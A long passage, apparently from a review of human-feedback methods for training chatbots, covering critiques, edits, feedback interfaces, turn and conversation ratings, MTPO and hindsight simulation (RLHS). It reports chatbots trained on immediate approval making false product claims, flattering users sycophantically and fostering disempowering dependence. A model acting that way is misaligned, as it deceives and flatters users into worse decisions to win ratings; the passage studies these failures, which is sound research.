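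The researchers can also use the description to create more data. If someone says she chose by colour and shape, the researchers infer that the other four features did not matter. They can then swap the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keep her verdict. Each of the four can be swapped or left alone, so one answer yields up to 2⁴ = 16 comparisons.

In simulations, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples, especially when only one or three of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, gave similar results. People who compared every feature without describing their reasons took longer than those who only chose a mushroom. Those who also described their reasons did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 12 people per group.

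The researchers gave participants the formula for a tasty mushroom and taught them to use it, so they knew exactly why one mushroom was better than another. But someone who prefers one reply to another may be unsure why, or may give a sensible reason that had little to do with her choice. The study also trained only simple linear reward models, not a language model. Swapping features is much harder in text, as *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* acknowledges, since nobody can swap the tone of two replies without changing anything else.

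### From critiques and edits to training data

Before 2023, researchers had found a way to train on critiques without first defining a list of features. As Wu and colleagues describe it, a refinement model takes the original reply and a person's critique and writes revised replies. A reward model chooses the best revision, and the policy learns to imitate it. Other systems store the critiques in a memory that the model consults when it answers later requests.

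In the Lisbon example, the refinement model would be given the critique "There's no lift, and my mother can't manage stairs" and perhaps recommend a different hotel. This approach preserves much of the critique, but the reward model may choose a fluent revision that ignores the complaint, because it can't check which hotels have lifts. The policy is also trained on only the improved reply, so it will learn to check for lifts whenever someone mentions stairs only if enough other examples show the same pattern.

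A simpler pipeline would record only that the original reply was worse. Suppose a form lets the user mark one of ten sentences and choose one of eight reasons. The 80 possible answers can carry at most 6.3 bits, but if the pipeline converts each answer to "better" or "worse", at most one bit remains. The same limit would apply to a much longer critique. "There's no lift" and "This is too long" would both become "worse", and the reward model would train the same way on either.

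Pairing a revision with the original avoids some of this loss because the revision's wording can preserve information from the critique. If the pipeline always records the revision as the winner, the label is known in advance and adds no information.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues that compared simple good-or-bad judgements, free text and multiple-choice reasons for a failure. Combining types of feedback gave the best results, and feedback on particular parts of the system worked better than feedback on its overall output.

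Edits don't require a refinement model, because the person writes the better version. Developers can train the policy to imitate the edited text or pair it with the original as the preferred response.

It is harder to tell why someone made an edit. If a user deletes a paragraph about restaurants, the paragraph may have been false, too long, or no longer needed. Repeated edits can help, since a person who shortens every draft probably wants shorter drafts. Wu and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by asking workers to mark the errors before writing a corrected version, so each correction came with a reason.

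It is also risky to assume that people approve of whatever they leave unchanged. One user interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported looking at the overall structure of an output without checking every line. If the Lisbon user edits the opening and never notices the claim about the lift, a pipeline that makes this assumption would count the claim as acceptable. Other users said they fixed mediocre replies themselves. If they do this in another program, the developer never sees the corrections.

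### Getting users to say more

Most feedback from the public is much less detailed than a marked passage or a critique. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs buttons and 62.9% had said whether a regenerated reply was better, but only 29.0% had sent written comments. The proportions among all users were probably lower, because the sample came partly from AI forums and partly from people screened for having given feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used users' reports of false replies, together with other comparisons, to train reward models for GPT-4.

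Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people to find out why people write so little feedback. Eleven of them regularly used chatbots for complex tasks. Ten of the 16 complained that the chatbot lost track of what they were trying to do, and many of the experienced users dealt with this by starting again or doing the work themselves. Some knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words. Checking whether the chatbot had acted on a correction also took effort, particularly when it invented facts. Several inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

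From these interviews, the researchers identified four barriers: losing the shared goal, being unable to verify replies, struggling to express what is wrong, and giving too little information. They then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface meant to lower these barriers. Users can highlight passages in green or red and attach comments, which the system adds to their next message. They can open a side panel with questions from the model about a vague complaint, or have the model check a message before they send it. They can also undo a turn or compare two versions side by side.

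Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes with each on a writing task. The researchers coded every message that evaluated or corrected a reply.

| Messages giving feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Said what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Were clearly expressed | 77.6% | 84.8% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

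The difference in clarity was not statistically significant, and people still sent messages such as "Need one more version". The other gains are large, but the side panel prompted the model to elicit feedback with the same qualities that the researchers then measured. Some of the extra length may also be quoted text, since the system adds the highlighted passage to each comment.

Participants said that FeedbackGPT made it easier to give feedback, but nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of getting it right was on them. They rated their productivity and the quality of the finished text about the same in both conditions (3.91 and 3.87 out of five for quality). Sharma and colleagues did not update any model's weights, but they suggest that highlights, comments and the replies before and after a correction could serve as data for RLHF or DPO. Whether this would produce a better model is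 still untested.

Smaller changes to a feedback form can also affect what people report. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no way to give feedback. They asked 24 experts at eBay to assess a selection of these products, then had 13 eBay users try a mock-up of a new form, each with an imagined problem to report. The mock-up began with thumbs buttons, then offered eight ready-made reasons and an optional text box. Most users liked the reasons and thought a company would be more likely to act on them. But many did not realise they could choose more than one, and some took "Do you have any other feedback?" to mean the text box was only for problems missing from the list.

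The experts had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate" in existing forms, so a developer who trained separate reward models on those two labels would pass that confusion on to the policy. Frik and colleagues did not test any form on a live product or train a model. They also found a more basic problem with the thumbs buttons. When a reply contained both generated text and recommended listings, people disagreed about whether the thumbs below it referred to the listings, the whole reply or the AI feature in general.

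## Rating each reply or the whole conversation

The thumbs buttons also leave it unclear whether a user who presses thumbs-up under the sixth reply is rating that reply or the whole conversation. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that separates the two. People who use it to donate their chats to researchers can rate each reply as it arrives, or open a list of conversations from the last 24 hours and rate each one as a whole. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider ratings of single replies more precise and sometimes easier to give, since the user doesn't have to go back over the conversation. But the two kinds of rating can conflict, and a developer who collects both has to decide which one the policy should learn from.

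### Two conversations with the same average

In this invented example, two users each plan a trip to Lisbon with the model and rate each of its six replies from 1 to 5. In the first conversation, Recovery, the model recommends a guesthouse up a steep hill in its third reply. The user objects, and the model finds a hotel on flat ground and works out a good tram route. In the second, Decline, the model begins with excellent suggestions and ends with generic lists of sights.

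| | Recovery | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of replies 1 to 6 | 4, 4, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Worst reply | 2 | 3 |
| Last reply | 5 | 3 |
| Average of worst and last | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average weighted towards early replies | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Average weighted towards late replies | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The last two rows use weights that fall from 6 to 1 or rise from 1 to 6. If each user also gave one rating at the end, that rating would depend on how she combined her impressions. A user who can't forgive the guesthouse would rate Recovery below Decline, while one who mainly remembers how the conversation ended would rate Recovery well above Decline. A developer who trains on the average treats the two as equally good.

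Adding up the ratings instead of averaging them could also reward a policy for prolonging conversations, because every turn increases the sum. Twelve replies rated 3 add up to 36, more than the 30 from six replies rated 5.

A rating at the end of the conversation can also reflect faults that no single reply contains, such as recommending the same restaurant in three separate replies. But raters give both kinds of rating before anyone has stayed at the hotel, so neither can reflect whether its stairs turn out to be a problem.

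### Beginnings, endings and worst moments

In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch reported that people formed a better impression of someone described as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" than of someone described with the same words in reverse order. This is a primacy effect, in which early information counts for more than later information; the opposite is a recency effect. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) review research on these effects in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* and note that recency is stronger when people judge immediately, while the last items are still fresh. A rating requested as soon as a chat ends might therefore depend more on the last few replies than one requested the next day.

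According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and they take little account of how long it lasted. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested the rule on 32 students in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, the students held a hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so. When later asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

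The row "average of worst and last" gives the Lisbon conversations' scores under this rule. The cold water was unpleasant throughout, but a conversation can have both good and bad moments, so it isn't obvious which is the peak. If the best reply counts as the peak, Recovery scores 5.0 and Decline 4.0.

A proper test of the rule with a chatbot would keep the replies the same and change only their order, or add a slightly better ending to a bad conversation. No such experiment seems to have been published, and the existing evidence is mostly correlational, so it is unknown whether the rule applies to chatbots.

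The closest study on worst moments is *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025). In it, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with language models about their own tasks and worries. After each conversation, they rated the empathy of every reply on seven aspects, such as whether the model understood their feelings, and then rated the conversation as a whole. If they had rated any reply as poor on any aspect, their overall rating was 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the model and for characteristics of the user and the task. GPT-4 scored only 0.35 points higher when instructed to be empathic.

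This doesn't show that the worst reply has extra weight. A poor reply also lowers the average, and Suh and colleagues did not adjust for the average rating. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer (11.7 turns against 9.5), so there were more chances for something to go wrong. Participants had also just reviewed every reply, so they may have been thinking of the bad one when they gave the overall rating.

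There is somewhat more evidence on endings. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, found that a successful suggestion in the final turn mattered more for the overall impression than success in earlier turns. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) also reports a larger effect for later turns. In the latter study, the average of the turn ratings matched third parties' ratings of the whole dialogue reasonably well, but not the participants' own ratings. A developer who pays outsiders to rate replies one by one may therefore get an average that doesn't represent the user's experience.

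*Tartan* (2018) describes a chatbot built for an Amazon competition. Users rated conversations that ended with the bot's goodbye script 11% higher than those that Amazon's software cut off after detecting that the user wanted to leave. The bot's developers attribute the difference to the script, but the user's words determined which ending they got, and someone who abruptly tells a bot to stop may already be annoyed with it.

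*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger effect for beginnings. In the study, 334 people chatted with a bot about assigned topics, such as gratitude or depression, and then reported how happy they felt. The researchers predicted happiness from how much more positive or negative each of a person's messages was than expected. The first message had a weight of 2.20, the last 0.97 and those in between 0.55. However, the study measured mood, not opinions of the chatbot. The tone of a first message also presumably depends a good deal on the assigned topic, which could explain much of its weight.

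### Which method detects which difference

Smith and colleagues compared five ways of judging which of two chatbots is better. In each conversation, a crowdworker played an assigned persona, and the worker and the bot each took six turns.

Three of the methods were pairwise. In the turn-by-turn version, the worker chose between two models' replies after each of her messages, and the conversation continued from her choice. In the whole-conversation version, a worker read two finished conversations and chose the speaker she would rather talk to. A variant used conversations that each model had held with itself. In the other two methods, the worker talked to a single model, marked each reply as she went, and rated the model from 1 to 5 at the end.

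The researchers tested BlenderBot 3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, against three alternatives that they expected to be worse: the same model without its minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version without fine-tuning on dialogue. The table shows how often BlenderBot 3B won when workers judged which reply or partner they would prefer in a long conversation. The whole-conversation column excludes tests in which models talked to themselves.

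| Advantage of BlenderBot 3B | Pairwise, each turn | Pairwise, whole conversation | One model, each turn | One model, final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| More parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Workers detected the effect of fine-tuning best when they chose between replies at every turn. The model without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense in context, and Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice this more easily when they are taking part in the conversation. Asked which model sounded more human, workers picked the fine-tuned BlenderBot 3B 93% of the time when choosing turn by turn, but only 54% of the time when reading whole conversations. They detected the difference in length much better when they saw both models side by side. The difference in size was hard to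 detect with any method, though final ratings worked slightly better than the others.

The turn-by-turn figures make that method look better than it is, because Smith and colleagues chose the way of counting that separated the models most. They left out the first turn and gave each conversation to the model that won more of the remaining turns. If every choice after the first turn counts separately, the 93% for fine-tuning falls to 82%, which is still well above 70%. The 74% for longer replies falls to 67%, clearly below the result for whole conversations.

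Leaving out the first turn also hid the fact that BlenderBot 3B won only 26% of first turns against its much smaller version, apparently because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often. In a plain average over turns, a missing greeting can lower a model's score as much as a bad answer later on.

Another limitation of turn-by-turn choices is that a model that tends to repeat or contradict itself has less opportunity to do so, because the conversation always continues from the preferred reply and soon contains text from both models. Each pairwise method took about six hours of work per pair of models and question, so time isn't a reason to choose one over another. The single-model ratings varied so much from day to day that the researchers had to test all four models at the same time.

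Smith and colleagues also found that later turns generally predicted the final rating better than earlier ones. They suggest that workers may remember the latest turns more strongly. Another possible explanation is that by the fifth reply a worker has an opinion of the whole conversation, which affects both her mark for that reply and her final rating.

### Differences between raters

Turn ratings also depend on who gives them. For *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 8,060 ratings from 115 Chinese speakers who used an assistant to plan meals, gifts, trips and courses of study. Participants rated every reply from 1 to 5, but only after the conversation had ended. The average rating was 4.23, and about 16% of replies got 3 or less.

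The researchers then had a language model predict the ratings. When the model had only the conversation and the task, its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.21 with the real ratings, whatever its instructions. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the model also had the user's profile and a summary of her ratings on other kinds of task, and the researchers adjusted its scores to her usual range. A much simpler method, which found a similar reply in the user's earlier conversations and copied her rating of it, reached 0.33. Knowing the user's past ratings was therefore more useful than any of the general marking schemes.

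Part of this improvement may come from identifying which users rate generously. The correlation covers ratings from all users together, so predicting 5 for a generous rater and 4 for a strict one raises it, even without any information about what either of them wants. Since participants rated only their own conversations, the study can't show how often two people would disagree about the same reply. Either kind of difference makes ratings harder to predict for a reward model that doesn't have the rater's identity as an input.

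Wang and colleagues used their predictor to build PersTurnBench, a benchmark that replays 300 recorded turns. A new model writes the next reply, and the predictor estimates how the original user would have rated it. The predictor's correlation is 0.36, so its scores can offer only rough guidance, and the researchers recommend using the benchmark for a first screening before studies with people. The replay stops after the new reply, so a model that asks a useful question gets no credit for what it could have done with the answer.

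### A question that pays off three turns later

Suppose the Lisbon user asks where to stay but doesn't mention her mother's trouble with stairs. The model could recommend the guesthouse, or it could first ask whether either of them has difficulty walking. With invented ratings again, the recommendation might be rated 4, and the replies after it 3, 2 and 2 as the problem comes out, for a total of 11. The question might get only 2, because the user wanted an answer, but the replies after it might get 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. A policy trained to get the best rating for its next reply will recommend the guesthouse, even though asking first leads to a higher total.

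Even careful raters can't easily judge how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) points out that a rater can't tell whether asking the user a question was better than answering until she sees what the user says and how the model uses it. The paper warns that preferences collected turn by turn could therefore bias training.

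A single rating at the end includes the benefit of the question but doesn't show which reply earned it. It also holds less information, at most 2.3 bits for a rating out of five, compared with 13.9 for six such ratings. If the developers gave every reply in Recovery the same final score, they would reward the guesthouse recommendation as much as the reply that corrected it. Facial reactions recorded during the chat might help divide the score among the replies. Without them, the training algorithm has to infer from many conversations which replies tend to lead to good endings.

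### Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

Lang and colleagues developed a method for doing this called Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). The feedback is a choice between two finished conversations that began from the same prompt. If P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a conversation by policy π wins against one by policy π′, the aim is to find

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

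This is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Any policy ties with itself on average, so the best one wins at least half the time against every other. Unlike Bradley–Terry, this objective doesn't require each conversation to have a fixed score, so it can handle cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In each round of training, the policy holds two conversations with a simulated partner. A preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs, estimates the probability that one conversation would be preferred to the other. A value model assigns credit, as in PPO, but estimates the chance of being preferred once per turn instead of once per token. The usual penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model.

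Without the penalty, the theoretical version of the update is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(η·Q),

where Q is the chance of winning after that reply and η sets the size of the step. Say the policy asks the Lisbon user about walking 20% of the time and recommends the guesthouse the other 80%. Conversations that start with the question win 70% of their comparisons, and the others win 45%. With η = 2, one update raises the probability of asking from 20% to 29%, even if every rater would have preferred the recommendation at that moment.

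The main test was a simulated lesson in which one language model played a teacher and another played a student who might learn best from discussion, lectures or practical work. The teacher didn't know the student's preference in advance. Google's Gemini Ultra chose the better of two lessons according to a description of good teaching. For comparison, the researchers trained other teachers with turn-by-turn feedback, in which a language model chose between two possible replies after considering their effect on the whole lesson.

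With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, ordinary RLHF on whole lessons beat RLHF on single turns 82% of the time. The best variant of MTPO beat single-turn RLHF about 93% to 95% of the time and whole-lesson RLHF 86% of the time. With a 770-million-parameter teacher, whole-lesson RLHF beat single-turn RLHF only 55% of the time, while MTPO beat single-turn RLHF 72% of the time. The smaller teacher therefore gained mostly from MTPO's learning method and only a little from the switch to whole-lesson feedback alone.

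The researchers also tried showing the judge how the lesson continued after each of two replies before it chose between them. As rated by a smaller judge model, this worked no better for RLHF than judging the replies alone. Lang and colleagues suggest this may be because such a judgement depends on how the current policy would continue, so it goes out of date as the policy changes.

In a second test, the policy played a car dealer trying to get a high price. MTPO, trained only on comparisons, reached an average price score of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 of a policy trained on the prices themselves. RLHF on whole conversations reached 53.2. The comparisons favoured the higher price, so the policy learned to serve the seller. A customer comparing the same conversations might well have preferred the ones with lower prices.

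Other researchers have adapted simpler methods for the same purpose. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists DMPO, a version of DPO for agents that work over several turns, and multi-turn versions of DPO and KTO, a related method.

Nobody has yet shown that MTPO's gains hold with human judges. Language models played both parties in its tests, and the preferences came from a language model or from the sale price. A person would have to read two whole conversations to make each comparison.

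## Asking at once or after the consequences are known

A rater who has read two whole conversations about a trip to Lisbon still hasn't stayed at either recommended hotel, so her rating is partly a prediction of how each trip would go. Most of what she knows about the hotels comes from the model she is judging. The policy can therefore earn a better rating either by giving advice that leads to a better trip or by making her expect a better trip than she would have.

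### Expected and actual usefulness

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a formal account of the difference. In simplified notation, let m be the model's message, a(m) the action the user takes after reading it, and w the facts that decide how the action turns out. The usefulness of the action, given those facts, is u(a(m), w). Immediate feedback rewards the foresight value

F(m) = Σ b(w | m) · u(a(m), w),

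where b(w | m) is the probability that the user assigns to w after reading the message. Hindsight feedback rewards the hindsight value

H(m) = Σ p(w) · u(a(m), w),

where p(w) doesn't depend on the message. Both sums run over all the possible facts w. The message affects H only by changing what the user does, but it affects F by changing what she believes as well. A false claim can therefore raise F while lowering H.

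Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if the product lacks a feature the customer needs. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the shop's three models has it. The chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one does, and she is 90% sure that this is true. She expects buying it to score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

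| Chatbot's answer | What she does | Expected score (F) | Actual score (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K | Buys it | 0.8 | −1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores mean she prefers the false answer 69% of the time when asked at once, but only 27% of the time after switching the television on, even though her tastes haven't changed. Collecting a larger number of immediate judgements wouldn't solve the problem. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but a claim that raises everybody's hopes pushes all the labels in the same direction.

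How long a developer should wait depends on how quickly later consequences stop mattering. Liang and colleagues assume that each step in time counts γ times as much as the one before. If observation stops after N steps, the measured difference between two policies is then off by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ),

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in a single step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.38 after 30. The error shrinks quickly, but only because the formula gives little weight to anything far off. Someone who took bad advice about a pension might not accept that weighting.

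### How RLHS simulates the outcome

Waiting for real customers to regret their purchases would be slow, and the bad advice would harm some of them. Liang and colleagues therefore developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which a language model predicts the consequences of the advice and the judge sees this prediction before evaluating the advice.

Each training example starts with a fictional shop. A program picks one of ten product categories and generates three products, each with a price and eight features that may be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees all of these details, while the customer sees at most the prices and has one absolute requirement.

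A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer who talks to the chatbots of two stores and decides which product to buy, if any. The same model then acts as the world model and simulates the consequence of the decision, such as a television turning out not to have 8K. Finally, as the customer again, it judges which store served it better. With "partial hindsight", it judges with only the kind of information a real buyer would have, while "oracle hindsight" gives it everything.

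The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation. They used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, either through a reward model with PPO or directly with DPO. They also trained other copies of these models on verdicts that the judge gave without seeing any outcome. They call this condition RLHF, although a language model supplied the verdicts in both conditions.

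Letting one model supply the evidence for judging another may seem risky, especially if both are the same model. Liang and colleagues answer that developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model's mistakes then don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its score by distorting the prediction. The mistakes still affect training, however. If a world model wrongly assumed that every Lisbon guesthouse had a lift, the chatbot would learn to send people with bad knees to guesthouses.

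In the simulated shops, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback satisfied its customers but served them badly. After PPO training, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility (the purchase score described above) was −0.71. With partial hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18. When Llama-2-7B was used as its own world model, its predictions were less accurate, but utility still reached 0.12.

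DPO on immediate feedback also led to negative utility, though closer to zero, at −0.51. Satisfaction rose and utility fell in the same way when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses. Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a public benchmark, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after RLHS.

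### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. One version was trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Each of the ten shopping scenarios had 20 participants, ten for each version.

Participants could ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price, or make a decision, but they couldn't type freely. The chatbot's answers had been generated in advance. After deciding, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

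| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance with 100 people per group, so a developer who asked only at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer either version. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the ratings differed by more than a point. Immediate satisfaction correlated with true utility for the RLHS version, but not significantly for the other. Honest answers thus made the early rating more informative, because customers had accurate facts to base it on.

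These results come from a setting unusually favourable to hindsight. The customer has one requirement and a table shows whether each product meets it, so predicting the outcome takes little more than checking the purchase against the table. To predict how the Lisbon trip would go, a world model would need information about the stairs, the mother's knees and how far the two of them want to walk each day. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect over a long period.

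The participants also had little at stake. They received $1.10 for about five minutes' work, chose a television they would not actually get, and learned the "long-term" outcome moments later. The answers came from only ten scenarios, so the study is better evidence of how people react to being misled than of how often the two chatbots would mislead them across a shop's full range of products.

A separate study checked the simulated judge against people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the judge chose the same store as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority in 80% of scenarios would still match all ten about 11% of the time. Liang and colleagues say the participants chose after talking to both stores, and don't mention revealing the outcome to them. The check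 therefore supports the simulation of immediate judgements more than the simulation of hindsight judgements.

Partial hindsight can also miss a false claim, even in these simple shops. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. She paid $180 too much but had no reason to complain, because the racks did adjust. Her purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher, but real buyers rarely learn about every product they passed over.

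### Thumbs-up for conversations that may do harm

Real conversations have no answer key, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in the text of conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

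Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the model may give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that her colleagues are conspiring against her.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when she leaves moral questions to the model, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
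- Action distortion potential arises when the model takes over decisions that depend on her values, for example by scripting a break-up message that she sends word for word.

The study's main sample was 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate rating would meet it even if the person chose mild, and the study's main comparisons depend on the line between those two levels.

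Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a second sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of potential, moderate and severe cases received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than the sample as a whole. They report the same pattern across conversation topics, so a preference for personal over technical topics doesn't seem to explain it.

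They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations (about 270) showed that a user had acted against her values. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives, then came back to say they regretted it. One summary of such cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Another 0.048% of conversations (about 720) showed that a user had adopted a false belief. Most of these users still expressed the belief and voiced no regret, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.

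The ratings differ in the same way. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, got far fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs got more. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high ratings for conversations that led to false beliefs are a harder problem for hindsight feedback, since waiting doesn't improve the judgement of someone who never discovers that she was misled.

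Sharma and colleagues give several reasons for caution. A thumbs-up in this data applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the troubling reply. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated the conversation without that reply. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. Because the study looked at each conversation separately, and someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so, the counts of actual harm are probably too low. The high ratings may also partly reflect a genuine wish to let someone else decide.

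A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce the preferences found in raw thumbs data. The researchers generated 360 prompts likely to invite disempowering replies, sampled up to 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard reward model (which they call a preference model) to select the best. Selecting from more replies barely changed how often the selected reply was disempowering. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it did little to filter out disempowering ones on these prompts.

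### Preferring advice that takes one's side

An experiment can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning people different advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

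Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then measured the effect of such advice. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. One of these experiments also varied the warmth of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

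| Effect of sycophantic advice, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

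The measure of willingness to repair the relationship covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. A preference comparison collected at that moment would therefore have favoured the reply that made people less willing to apologise.

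The live chat exaggerates the choice that developers face. According to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), it used two chatbots, both versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. (The preprint's tests used an older version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery.) The live chat had no neutral chatbot because pilot readers tended to take neutral replies as support, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

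Unlike the imagined disputes, the participants' own conflicts had no forum verdict to serve as an outside standard. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them a greater willingness to apologise wasn't necessarily an improvement. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions a few minutes after the advice. They didn't ask weeks later whether anyone had apologised, how the other person had responded, or whether the participant still thought highly of the chatbot. Their results show that immediate approval can favour one-sided advice, but not that the same people would reject it in hindsight.

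### Objections to waiting

Most users won't come back to report what happened, and those who do may not be representative. Suppose 10,000 people follow a model's hotel advice and 2,000 of them have a bad trip. If 6% of the disappointed and 1% of the satisfied write back, the developer receives 120 complaints and 80 compliments. Judging by these reports, the advice seems to fail 60% of the time, but the true rate is 20%.

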